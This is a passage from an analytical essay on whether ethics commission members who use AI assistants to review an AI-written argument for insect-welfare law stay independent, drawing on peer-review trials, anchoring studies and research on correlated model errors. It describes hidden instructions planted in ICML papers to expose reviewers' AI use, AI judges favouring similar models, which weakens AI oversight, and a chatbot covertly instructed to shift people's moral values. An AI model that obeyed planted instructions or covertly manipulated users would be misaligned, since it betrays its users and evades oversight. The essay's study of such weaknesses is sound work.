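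Philosophers draw a similar distinction about moral testimony, which is telling someone that an act is right or wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls it pure when it gives no reasons, as when a friend says only "it is wrong to eat animals". Many philosophers find it odd to settle a moral question by trusting such a statement, but few object to trusting a friend on whether animals can suffer, or to taking moral advice and assessing it critically.

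Hills's explanation is that deference leaves a person without moral understanding. Someone who understands why a moral claim is true can

- follow another person's explanation of it;
- explain it in her own words;
- draw the conclusion from the reasons;
- supply the right reasons when given the conclusion;
- do the last two for similar cases as well.

A member who merely accepts the assistant's verdict on the insect argument may have none of these abilities. Hills compares such a person to a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to, and so does the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* reports that the philosopher Sarah McGrath has also argued that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action.

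Deference can still be the better choice for some people. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism and racism but is bad at recognising subtle cases. He should therefore believe the women who point them out. A commission member with equally poor judgement about animals might do well to defer to a good assistant, but the government would then receive the assistant's verdict under her name.

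The objection is right that a member who understands the reasons is better placed than one who accepts a verdict, but she won't necessarily catch the author's mistakes. As Hills defines understanding, a person can understand why a claim is true only if it is true. A member who has followed a subtly flawed argument may still restate it fluently and feel exactly as she would if it were sound.

Moral arguments also differ from proofs in that they usually weigh considerations against one another, and one that the author left out may change the result. No further fact can overturn a valid proof from true premises, so a student who has checked every line has checked everything. A member can verify every sentence of the insect argument and never ask whether the law would push feed producers back to fishmeal. Even if the argument is logically valid, she needs that answer to decide whether to accept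 its premise that a modest chance of pain obliges legislators to act.

A small software experiment shows how a reviewer can check a text thoroughly and still miss what it leaves out. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, planted a bug in each of five short programs and had Claude review each program five times without a description of what it was meant to do. Claude found every bug in a first set, which contained only textbook mistakes. In a second set, each program broke a convention of some trade. One estimated interest rates by a method that bond markets do not use, though nothing in the code looked wrong. In all five reviews, Claude missed this, raised a different concern about whether the data were in order, and declared the program correct. Zietsman chose the bugs to test the idea and calls the results only directional. The results also count against an extreme version of the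 worry about shared sources, since a model can evidently catch common mistakes in the kind of code it writes itself.

A good reviewer also asks what is missing from the argument, and it matters where her answer comes from. If she thinks of the fishmeal because she once worked in animal feed, her check is her own and the objection succeeds. If she asks the author model what it left out, she depends on it to identify its own omission. Two of Hills's abilities may help her find omissions, because applying the reasons to a similar case can bring up a consideration that the original text never mentioned. In the earlier panel figures, any member who judged for herself received full credit, so the figures overstate the contribution of members who check only what is in front of them.

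### People share sources too

The premise that reviewers miss what the author model missed has an exact form in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which deals with software:

chance that a flaw gets through = author's flaw rate × reviewer's miss rate + covariance

Both rates are averages over all topics. The covariance is positive if author and reviewer tend to do badly on the same topics. Suppose that half of all topics are easy and half are hard. On an easy topic, the author makes a certain kind of mistake 10 percent of the time and the reviewer overlooks it 10 percent of the time. On a hard topic, both figures are 50 percent. Each rate then averages 30 percent, and multiplying the averages implies that the mistake will get past review in 9 percent of arguments. The true figure is 13 percent, because the reviewer is most likely to overlook the mistake on the topics where the author is most likely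 to make it.

This calculation also applies when no AI is involved. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people separately write 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Commission members who share teachers, books and intellectual fashions may also make the same mistakes, so it is fair to ask why sharing an AI assistant should be any worse.

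A shared source matters partly because review depends on whether reviewers share the author's errors, as well as one another's. Suppose that all nine members studied economics and tend to overlook harms that are hard to price. They will be poor at catching such omissions, but their background doesn't make an AI author more likely to overlook those harms. If the members instead consult the model that wrote the argument, they take on the same weaknesses that shaped it.

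People's mistakes also seem to be more varied. Zietsman cites a 2025 study of software tests in which language models' errors were much more alike than people's. AI reviewers of scientific papers also repeated one another's criticisms more than human reviewers did. Neither finding concerns moral judgement, but both suggest that nine people with similar educations would still differ more than nine answers from one assistant.

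This reply has a limit, because models learn from human writing. If the books that the members read treat animal welfare as a matter of pain and numbers, the model was probably trained on them too. Members who stopped using the assistant would still share that blind spot with the author, so an assistant can only add to an overlap that already exists.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this overlap by comparing how often a reviewer misses the author's own flaws with how often she misses flaws someone else planted. If members who used an assistant missed 60 percent of the author model's flaws and 40 percent of the planted ones, the ratio would be 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean independence. Nobody appears to have measured this for moral arguments. For now, the premise rests on evidence from other fields and on signs that models favour answers from models like themselves.

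### Help that improves a review

Reviewers who share an AI assistant may still catch more of the author's errors if its help makes them better at reviewing. In the largest trial of such help, at ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*) randomly divided the submitted papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for AI feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 sent private comments on it. Reviewers could ignore the comments, which dealt with vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

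Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the nearly 19,000 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. Those 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure does not describe the typical review. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

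The trial is good evidence that AI can help reviewers express criticisms more clearly, and a commission would benefit from the same help. A government can do little with "the evidence is weak", but if it reads "the evidence on crickets comes from one study", it knows what to look into. But the reviewers had already read the paper and reached a view, and the researchers had designed the system not to suggest new ideas. Thakkar and colleagues did not test whether reviewers found more real faults or whether their reviews became more alike.

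Even this restricted system sometimes supplied content. One reviewer complained that a paper covered image classification but no other visual tasks. The system suggested two questions, one about how the method might be adapted and one about what challenges would arise, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. If several commission members accepted suggestions like these, their objections could converge even though each member started with her own complaint.

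### Catching the model's mistakes

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether people notice when a model helping them is wrong. In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four.

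Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55 percent to 71 percent, but the model alone would have scored 75 percent. On the question that the model had got wrong, only 72 of the 192 participants (38 percent) ended up with the right answer, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Only 40 of the 192 participants, about one in five, overcame the model's mistake by questioning it, either drawing out a contradiction or piecing together the answer from further questions.

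Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall results, but they were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Still, it suggests that a commission member should ask for the case on each side before asking which side is right.

Study 2 gave people more time and outside sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants with the list scored 73 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent.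 Experts thought only about 40 percent of the points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Doing research online made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants took support for any part of the model's reasoning as support for its conclusion. The same thing happened in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. A commission member might make the same mistake if she confirmed the insect argument's claim about how honeybees respond to injury and then became more confident that crickets feel pain.

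Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 percent, about the same as the assisted groups, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 and 6 in the assisted groups. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 assisted participants, while two others scored only 50 and 58 percent. If everyone had followed the model, all would have scored 75 percent and missed the same 12 questions. The unassisted group was small, the researchers did not assign people to it at random, and a wide spread of scores does not prove that its members missed different questions. Still, the results fit the worry well, because the assistant hardly changed average accuracy and may have led people to make the same mistakes.

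These questions had known answers, which moral questions often lack. The models are also old, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current assistant is wrong, though they may still show how people treat its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues expect people to find it harder to catch models in contradictions as the models become more consistent. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, those people seem to have succeeded partly by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy would help a member who grew up on a cricket farm more than one who has only the assistant to question.

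### Partial tests in ethics

A commission can test parts of a moral argument, so the claim that no outside test exists in ethics is too strong. There may still be no neutral way to certify an adviser. The philosopher Cholbi argues that what qualifies someone as a moral expert depends on which moral theory is correct.

The members can start by checking whether they would apply the argument's principle consistently. The insect argument relies on the principle that even a modest chance of pain obliges legislators to require quick killing. That principle seems to apply to farmers who spray their crops with slow-acting insecticides. If the members would never restrict those sprays, they must find a relevant difference or weaken the principle. This check could reveal implications of the principle that both the author model and the assistant missed, but it would not settle whether to protect more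 insects or fewer.

Beliefs can also be consistent and still be wrong. *Moral Knowledge* (Phillips, 2020), a review of McGrath's book of the same name, describes McGrath's example of someone who starts out believing that morality requires occasional random killing. This person could make all their other beliefs consistent with that one and still not be justified. Phillips replies that reaching consistency together may be the best a society can do. If so, a commission has a reason to want members who start from different convictions, but a shared assistant might give them all the same starting points.

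Testing the factual premises is more powerful. A specialist in insect nervous systems could say whether the evidence on honeybees applies to crickets, and an engineer could say whether the recommended methods kill faster. Either might correct an error that both the author model and the assistant had made, if the experts did not get their answers from the same assistant. McGrath adds that facts can bear on a moral claim in a less obvious way. If the members learned that researchers they admire for their care of animals routinely kill crickets slowly, they might become a little less sure that this is seriously wrong. They might equally well conclude that the researchers are less careful than they had thought.

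The commission can also ask the people whom the law would affect. A cricket farmer might say that the required equipment is too expensive for a family business, and a feed buyer might raise the switch to fishmeal. The author model and the assistant may have left out these considerations. An assistant might list similar objections on request, but *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that first-hand experience can matter to moral understanding in a way that Hills's list of abilities does not capture. This check is incomplete here because nobody can ask the crickets, the animals most affected. If the argument exaggerates or understates what they feel, farmers are unlikely to correct it, and they have a financial interest in one answer.

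Finally, members can check whether the argument leads to the wrong verdict in a clear case. If any chance of insect pain outweighed any harm to humans, it would be wrong for a parent to treat a child's head lice with a slow-acting lotion. Nobody on the commission is likely to accept that, so the test would expose an argument that gave tiny chances of pain absurd weight, but it would miss a smaller exaggeration.

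Even clear cases can mislead. McGrath observes that the injustice of slavery now seems obvious to many people, although the opposite once seemed obvious to many others who understood the question. Most people today may find it equally obvious that a cricket's death does not matter, and they may be wrong. A model trained on their writing could easily share the error. Phillips thinks more modest claims are safer, such as that causing pain is a reason not to do something. The insect argument is consistent with that claim, but so is any argument that gives this reason far too much or far too little weight.

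After all four tests, the members could still share a mistaken sense of how much a modest chance of pain matters, or all overlook a consideration that no witness raised. The premise about outside tests holds for these two kinds of error. It holds for the other kinds only if the commission skips the tests or asks the assistant to run them.

### How much of the argument stands

The argument applies most strongly to members who adopt the assistant's verdict, and almost as strongly to those who check only its summary. In both cases, the government should treat several members' approval as little more than one opinion.

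A shared source matters less when a member reads the whole argument and asks the assistant for objections, because the government loses assurance only on the points where she relied on the assistant to think of everything. The government loses even less when she asks where to find the evidence on crickets and then reads the studies herself, though she may never see a study that the assistant left out. Help with wording an opinion she has already reached should do the least harm, as long as the assistant doesn't add new points.

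The experiments suggest that careful people overestimate their ability to catch a model's mistakes once they have seen its answer, but they don't show how large the loss would be for a real commission. A member may be sincere when she says she checked everything, but the government would still need to know what she checked it against.

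## Deliberating without AI

The most direct way to keep an assistant's mistakes out of a review is to keep out the assistant. Unassisted deliberation means forming a verdict, or at least a first verdict, without consulting an AI system. An institution can arrange it in three ways:

- Full abstention: no reviewer uses AI at any stage.
- Sealed first verdict: each reviewer hands in a written verdict with reasons, may then consult AI, and records any change of mind and the reason for it.
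- Mixed panel: some reviewers abstain throughout, while the others use AI as they like.

### The commission under each rule

Under full abstention, all nine members read the insect argument itself and put their questions to a specialist in insect nervous systems. The rule protects their detachment, because they take no advice from the author model. It also protects their own judgement and removes one cause of correlated errors, though members who read the same misleading book may still make the same mistake. It does not ensure separation, since members can still talk to one another before they vote. The commission would have to decide what counts as using AI. A member who types "do crickets feel pain" into a search engine may get an AI-written summary above the results, and the specialist may have prepared for the meeting with a chatbot.

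If members seal a first verdict before consulting the assistant, the commission has two sets of votes. Suppose five members first support the proposal and four oppose it, but all nine support it after the consultation. If each member alone is right 70 percent of the time, as in case A, the five-to-four vote favours the proposal by only 7 to 3. Nine independent yes votes would favour it by 2,050 to 1, and a government that saw only the final tally could easily mistake it for nine independent votes. A government that sees both tallies knows that four members changed sides and can check whether they all gave the same reason. With respect to the assistant's influence, the sealed verdicts meet all four conditions of independence, but the final ones may meet none. The rule therefore helps only if somebody reads the sealed verdicts. Members might also put less work into a verdict that they expect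 to revise.

A mixed panel protects detachment and own judgement only for the members who abstain from using the assistant, but it also stops the assistant from linking their errors to those of their colleagues. Suppose five members abstain and the other four consult the author model, as in case C. A wrong proposal then passes 38 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent if all nine consult the author model and 10 percent if none do. If the proposal also needs a majority among the five abstainers, the figure falls to 15 percent, and right proposals still pass 83 percent of the time. However, the abstainers then largely decide the outcome. The chair can also compare the two groups, although with so few members a difference may be due to chance. Everyone has to vote before the discussion, because the members who used the assistant would otherwise pass its points on to those who abstained.

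### The trial at ICML

No published trial seems to have compared these rules in moral review. The closest evidence comes from scientific peer review at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers and had two policies for its reviewers. The conservative policy banned language models at every stage, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers ask a model to explain concepts, find related work and polish their text, but not to summarise the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review. In its sample workflow, reviewers were to form their judgement outside the AI system and return to it only for polishing.

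*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the two policies. The organisers randomly chose 1,686 of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved them to the ban. Only reviewers under the ban could review these papers, while reviewers under either policy could review the other 15,191. The table compares the two groups of papers.

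| | AI banned | Limited AI use permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The only clear differences were that reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer and that area chairs, who oversee each paper's review, rated them slightly higher. The higher ratings may partly reflect the extra length.

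The organisers also randomised the reviewers who were willing to work under either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one, placing 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. On the 940 papers that had a review from each group, the average scores differed by 0.002 points. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5 percent longer, and the area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

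### How many reviewers kept to the rules

In July 2026, after the reviewing ended, the researchers ran an anonymous survey. Of the 732 respondents who had reviewed under the ban, 165 (22.5 percent) said they had used a language model. Of the 425 under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5 percent) reported at least one forbidden use. About a quarter of the permissive group had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 15 percent had asked it for the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Those who admitted inappropriate or doubtful uses often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about what was allowed.

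These figures may well be too low. Fewer than one in ten reviewers answered the survey, which overrepresented the best-rated reviewers and excluded people the conference had already caught breaking the rules. The ban was also fairly easy to accept, because the reviewers under it had either asked for it or said they would accept either policy, except for some late recruits who had no choice.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the conference caught some violations. The organisers hid instructions in each paper that told any language model reading it to include two chosen phrases in its review. This exposed AI use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use it. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 submissions linked to 398 of these people, who were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. They also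 removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

The 795 reviews were only about 1.5 percent of those written under the ban. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, who give the paper to a model and paste in its answer. It would miss a member of the insect commission who asked a chatbot for objections and wrote them up herself. The penalty also depended on reviewers having their own papers in the competition, and a government has no similar leverage over commission members.

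### What the near-zero effects mean

The trial is good evidence that allowing limited help did not make reviewers noticeably kinder or harsher on average. The 95 percent confidence interval in the comparison of reviewers excludes an average shift of more than about 0.07 points in either direction. If assistants had pushed reviewers towards acceptance, as the author model does in case C, scores should have risen under the policy that allowed help.

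Averages are weak evidence of independence, however. In case B, the shared assistant made the commission's majority less accurate without changing its members' average accuracy. Similarly, the two ICML groups could have had the same average scores even if reviewers in one group shared many more mistakes. The nearly equal acceptance rates also don't show that the conference accepted equally good papers, because there was no answer key.

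If AI use made reviewers of the same paper agree more, their differences would cancel out less and the papers' average scores should vary more. The published standard deviation of those averages was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the permissive policy, which shows no sign of greater agreement. This check is crude, because many papers in the permissive group also had reviewers under the ban, and reviewers may have used a narrower range of scores when they had AI help. Written criticisms can also become more alike while scores stay the same, and Gusev found that critique overlap at ICML rose slightly that year.

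Rule-breaking makes the result still harder to interpret, because the trial compared two policies rather than AI use with abstention. In the survey, 91.5 percent of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used a model, against 22.5 percent under the ban. A program that detects AI-written text found a much smaller difference among the randomised reviewers, classifying 48 percent of reviews under the ban as human-written and 35 percent under the permissive policy. Such programs make mistakes, but if this one was roughly right, the ban changed how only about one review in eight was written, and even a sizeable effect of AI use would have been hard to see.

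The result for mixed panels has the same limits. Kim, Deng and colleagues compared papers on which none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the reviewers could use AI, and found similar outcomes. This is evidence against a large effect of the mix on average scores, but it doesn't show whether reviewers working without AI caught flaws that the others missed. The permissive policy also forbade asking the assistant for a verdict, which is the use that worries a government most.

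### Judging before or after the AI

Reviewers who seal a first verdict can still consult AI afterward, so the value of sealing it depends on whether judging first changes how they use the advice. Researchers have tested this mostly in medicine and in simple online tasks. The main worry is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one considers.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. The analysis covered 199 participants, and a simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly for 75 percent of the meals. Some participants saw its answer immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the answer, or wait 30 seconds for it. On the meals the AI got wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49 percent of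 the time, compared with 8 percent for those who saw its answer immediately and 27 percent for those using the three slower designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. Slowing people down therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all the meals, accuracy was about the same with the slower designs (57 percent) as with immediate advice (56 percent), and higher than without AI (42 percent).

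Experts show a similar but weaker pattern. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's suggestions with the image, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the second. Radiologists in the first group also agreed with each other more (0.55 against 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that people who start from the same advice reach more similar judgments, which is close to what a commission needs to know. But the groups were small, and overall accuracy was almost the same (91 and 90 percent).

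The radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 findings, which was about 5 percent of the findings on which they had disagreed with it. On the findings with the most reliable answers, this made them more accurate than the other group when the AI was wrong (66 against 62 percent) and less accurate when it was right (94 against 96 percent). Judging first may therefore make reviewers reluctant to change their minds, which would protect them from an assistant's errors but also lead them to reject its good advice.

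More recent evidence suggests this stubbornness depends on the kind of advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 that discussed and criticised their diagnoses. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent on average. Those who answered first scored 75 percent alone and 82 percent after consulting the AI. The difference between 85 and 82 could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, consulting the AI raised the second group's score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Unlike the radiologists, who had seen only flags and probabilities, these doctors got reasons and could argue with them. A commission member who discusses the insect argument with a chatbot is in much the same position, so the government should expect a good deal of revision after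 the sealed verdicts.

The trial also revealed a problem with showing the assistant a first verdict. Doctors in the second group pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it was given them and 3 percent when it was not. Although its instructions called for an independent analysis, the system tended to repeat what the doctor had written. A member who shows the assistant her sealed verdict and asks for a second opinion may therefore get a repeat of her own. She would do better to ask about the argument in a new conversation and compare the answers herself.

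Reviewers who have already formed a view still move towards an AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study of pathologists, experts' final estimates were on average about halfway between their unaided estimate and the AI's, whether or not the AI's was better, and the shift seemed larger under time pressure. Confidence may offer some protection. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42 percent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. Commission members who have never studied insects have little reason to be confident, so they may get little of this protection.

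The order of reading matters for AI summaries as well as verdicts. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary of product reviews and some of the reviews themselves. Whichever people read first anchored their opinion. Reading the reviews after the summary could still change that opinion, but reading the summary after the reviews could not. Participants often underestimated the summary's influence. Shopping is far from moral review, but the result supports the easy precaution of reading the full insect argument before any summary of it.

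The best evidence for working alone first comes from a study of essay writing. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote an essay with access to a language model early, late, throughout or not at all. When they had enough time, late access best preserved essay quality, and it made writers less prone to see only their own side than having no access did. Writers could use the model as a final check for viewpoints they had overlooked. When time was short, late access helped little, and people with early or continuous access did best. Working alone first could therefore benefit a commission with months to report, but probably not a state legislator with fifty votes to cast that day.

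Not every experiment has found that it matters whether people decide before or after consulting AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) says the effect of order is not entirely clear, and cites a large study by Green and Chen on ethical decision-making in which deciding first improved results. Fogliato and colleagues describe this as a marginal improvement in predictive accuracy, which is little evidence about how well people judge moral arguments. They also cite an earlier experiment of their own that found no effect of order.

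### What abstention costs

The largest drawback of deliberating without AI is that reviewers know less. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial did 7 to 10 percentage points worse without AI, even though they could use ordinary medical references. The insect commission would probably lose more on questions about nervous systems, since a good assistant helps most where the members know least. Expert witnesses could make up some of the loss, and they are easier to question in public than a chatbot. But they cost money, and a small ethics committee may have no expert to call.

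Reviewing without any AI also takes more time, though sealing a first verdict before consulting AI seems to add little. The radiologists spent about three minutes on an image in either order. In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors took about a minute longer per case when they answered first, but that difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, the difference was a minute and a half and statistically significant. Reading a long moral argument unaided is a much bigger task. At ICML, 76 percent of the reviewers who had used AI said it saved them time. A committee that gives up that saving must review fewer proposals or find more members.

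Working without AI burdens some reviewers more than others. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reported that a ban on AI writing help would hamper about 40 percent of the reviewers surveyed, some of whom might stop reviewing. This was one reason the organisers rejected a uniform ban. On the insect commission, a member who is dyslexic or writes in her second language would lose more than a professor would, and if she resigned, the commission would lose her convictions and experience. The commission could let her use AI to read the text aloud, translate it or correct her grammar. This exception would need limits, because writing assistants can shift people's opinions. It would also make the rule harder to enforce because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, an institution that permits polishing can no longer treat some signs of AI use as proof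 of a violation.

An unenforceable ban also burdens honest members most, because they go without AI while others quietly use it. The government then believes it has nine unassisted verdicts when it may have six. This could do more harm than open use, because the government would give a unanimous vote far too much weight.

A commission can avoid much of this because it is small. ICML had to trust thousands of people working alone, but nine members can spend a day in one room with the printed argument, no devices and a clerk who collects their verdicts. For a commission this small, sealing a first verdict before consulting AI seems better than avoiding AI entirely. The government gets one set of votes that the assistant did not influence during the review, and members can still use AI afterwards to find facts and objections they missed. Members who struggle with the text could have a human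 reader or more time.

No one could run a legislature this way. Members work in offices, cars and committee rooms, their staff prepare much of what they read, and they can use a chatbot on their phones at any time. A presiding officer could not inspect members' private conversations with a chatbot, and could hardly discard the vote of an elected member who had used one. At most, a legislature could realistically obtain a report from a panel that had reached its first verdicts without AI and publish it before the vote, though members might still ask a chatbot to summarise it.

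### Reviewers whom AI has already influenced

A member who deliberates without AI may still be influenced by her earlier conversations with it. She may have talked to an assistant about ethics, food or animals for years before the government appointed her. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements, and the shift was larger two weeks later than straight after the conversations. Participants did not realise that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of political conversations had faded after five to ten months, so a long enough break might help. Neither study establishes how long a commission's break would need to be, and an ordinary assistant, unlike the chatbot in the first study, has no instructions to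 persuade.

How much abstaining helps depends on what the member discussed with the assistant earlier. If the conversations were general, the assistant's influence is like a former teacher's, and she still has to judge this argument herself. Abstaining then prevents the worst loss of independence, because she cannot adopt the assistant's verdict. If she had already asked the author model whether farmed insects deserve protection, her sealed verdict may repeat much of its answer, and she might not remember where she got it.

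The same problem affects measuring an assistant's influence against unassisted panels. If most people have absorbed some of their moral views from a few widely used systems, a panel that abstains for a week will still partly reflect those systems. Comparing it with a panel that uses AI would then show only what the assistant added during the review, and would understate its total influence. Starting the abstention when members are appointed, rather than when the argument arrives, would help a little. A commission could also look for members who seldom use AI, but they may differ from other people in age, occupation or outlook, and their verdicts might differ for those reasons.

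## Consulting different AI systems

A commission could give its members different AI assistants. Three members might use one developer's assistant, three another's and three a third's, with nobody using the author model. If the assistants miss different flaws, the other six members may catch a flaw that three miss. Kohli describes how researchers who use AI systems to grade other systems' answers already assemble mixed panels for this reason. The Chat-IRB proposal would instead give a whole ethics board one adapted model.

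Using different AI models helps only if they err on different arguments, and the newest figures are discouraging. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of three recent models from different makers correlated at 0.56. The table applies that correlation to the nine-member model used for cases A to C, in which members follow an assistant half the time. When there are three assistants, each is as accurate as the members and advises three of them.

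| Who advises the nine members | Wrong proposals that pass |
|---|---|
| The author model | 83% |
| One other assistant | 25% |
| Three other assistants, errors correlated at 0.56 | 21% |
| Three other assistants, unrelated errors | 15% |
| Nobody | 10% |

Most of the improvement comes from dropping the author model, and variety among the replacements adds much less. The 0.56 figure comes from a different task and more accurate models, so the 21 percent estimate is only an illustration. The gain from dropping the author model also depends on the replacement judging the argument fairly.

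The members also have to divide the assistants among themselves. If all nine members consult all three assistants and follow the majority answer half the time, they share a source again. Wrong proposals then pass 18 percent of the time, even if the assistants' errors are unrelated, compared with 15 percent when each assistant advises three members.

### Measuring whether two models err alike

Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Suppose that two independent models each answer 90 percent of questions correctly. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. By chance alone, then, they match in being right or wrong 82 percent of the time. A measure called error consistency counts only the agreement above that level:

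error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 91 percent of questions, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5 percent of questions instead of 1 percent.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure for multiple-choice questions. The refined version counts two models as disagreeing when they choose different wrong answers. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split their probability almost evenly between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose different ones.

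They then tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine models judged other models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key, and the researchers checked each model's real ability with multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model right 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice test (51 against 41 percent). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. Accuracy explained part of this, but similarity and scores were still correlated, at between 0.35 and 0.65, after the researchers controlled for it.

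An assistant from another maker may therefore rate the insect argument too highly if the assistant resembles the model that wrote it. However, the judges in the study were grading factual answers, and the study found a correlation without establishing its cause.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. If it continues, a commission that replaces its assistants with better ones will see fewer mistakes but will have more trouble finding assistants whose mistakes differ from one another's.

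### Different makers, similar mistakes

The nine AI judges in Kohli's panel came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The insect commission has to make a similar judgment on a larger scale when it decides whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The judges were wrong about a third of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

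Choosing judges from different makers hardly helped. Judges from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than judges from different families, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different families. Claude and Gemini, for instance, had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Giving the more accurate judges more weight in the vote made almost no difference.

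Hossain and colleagues tested newer models, which are more accurate but whose errors are more alike. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had to choose the better of two AI answers. On 400 pairs from a general test, they were right 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a dataset built for safety training, they were right 71 percent of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.60. A majority vote on those 300 pairs was right 68 percent of the time, slightly less often than the average judge.

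Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the correlation. If the key is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer counts as wrong, and this matters more for accurate judges because they make few other errors. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10 percent of the labels and found little effect on the correlation, but they tested a panel of smaller models that made many more errors of their own.

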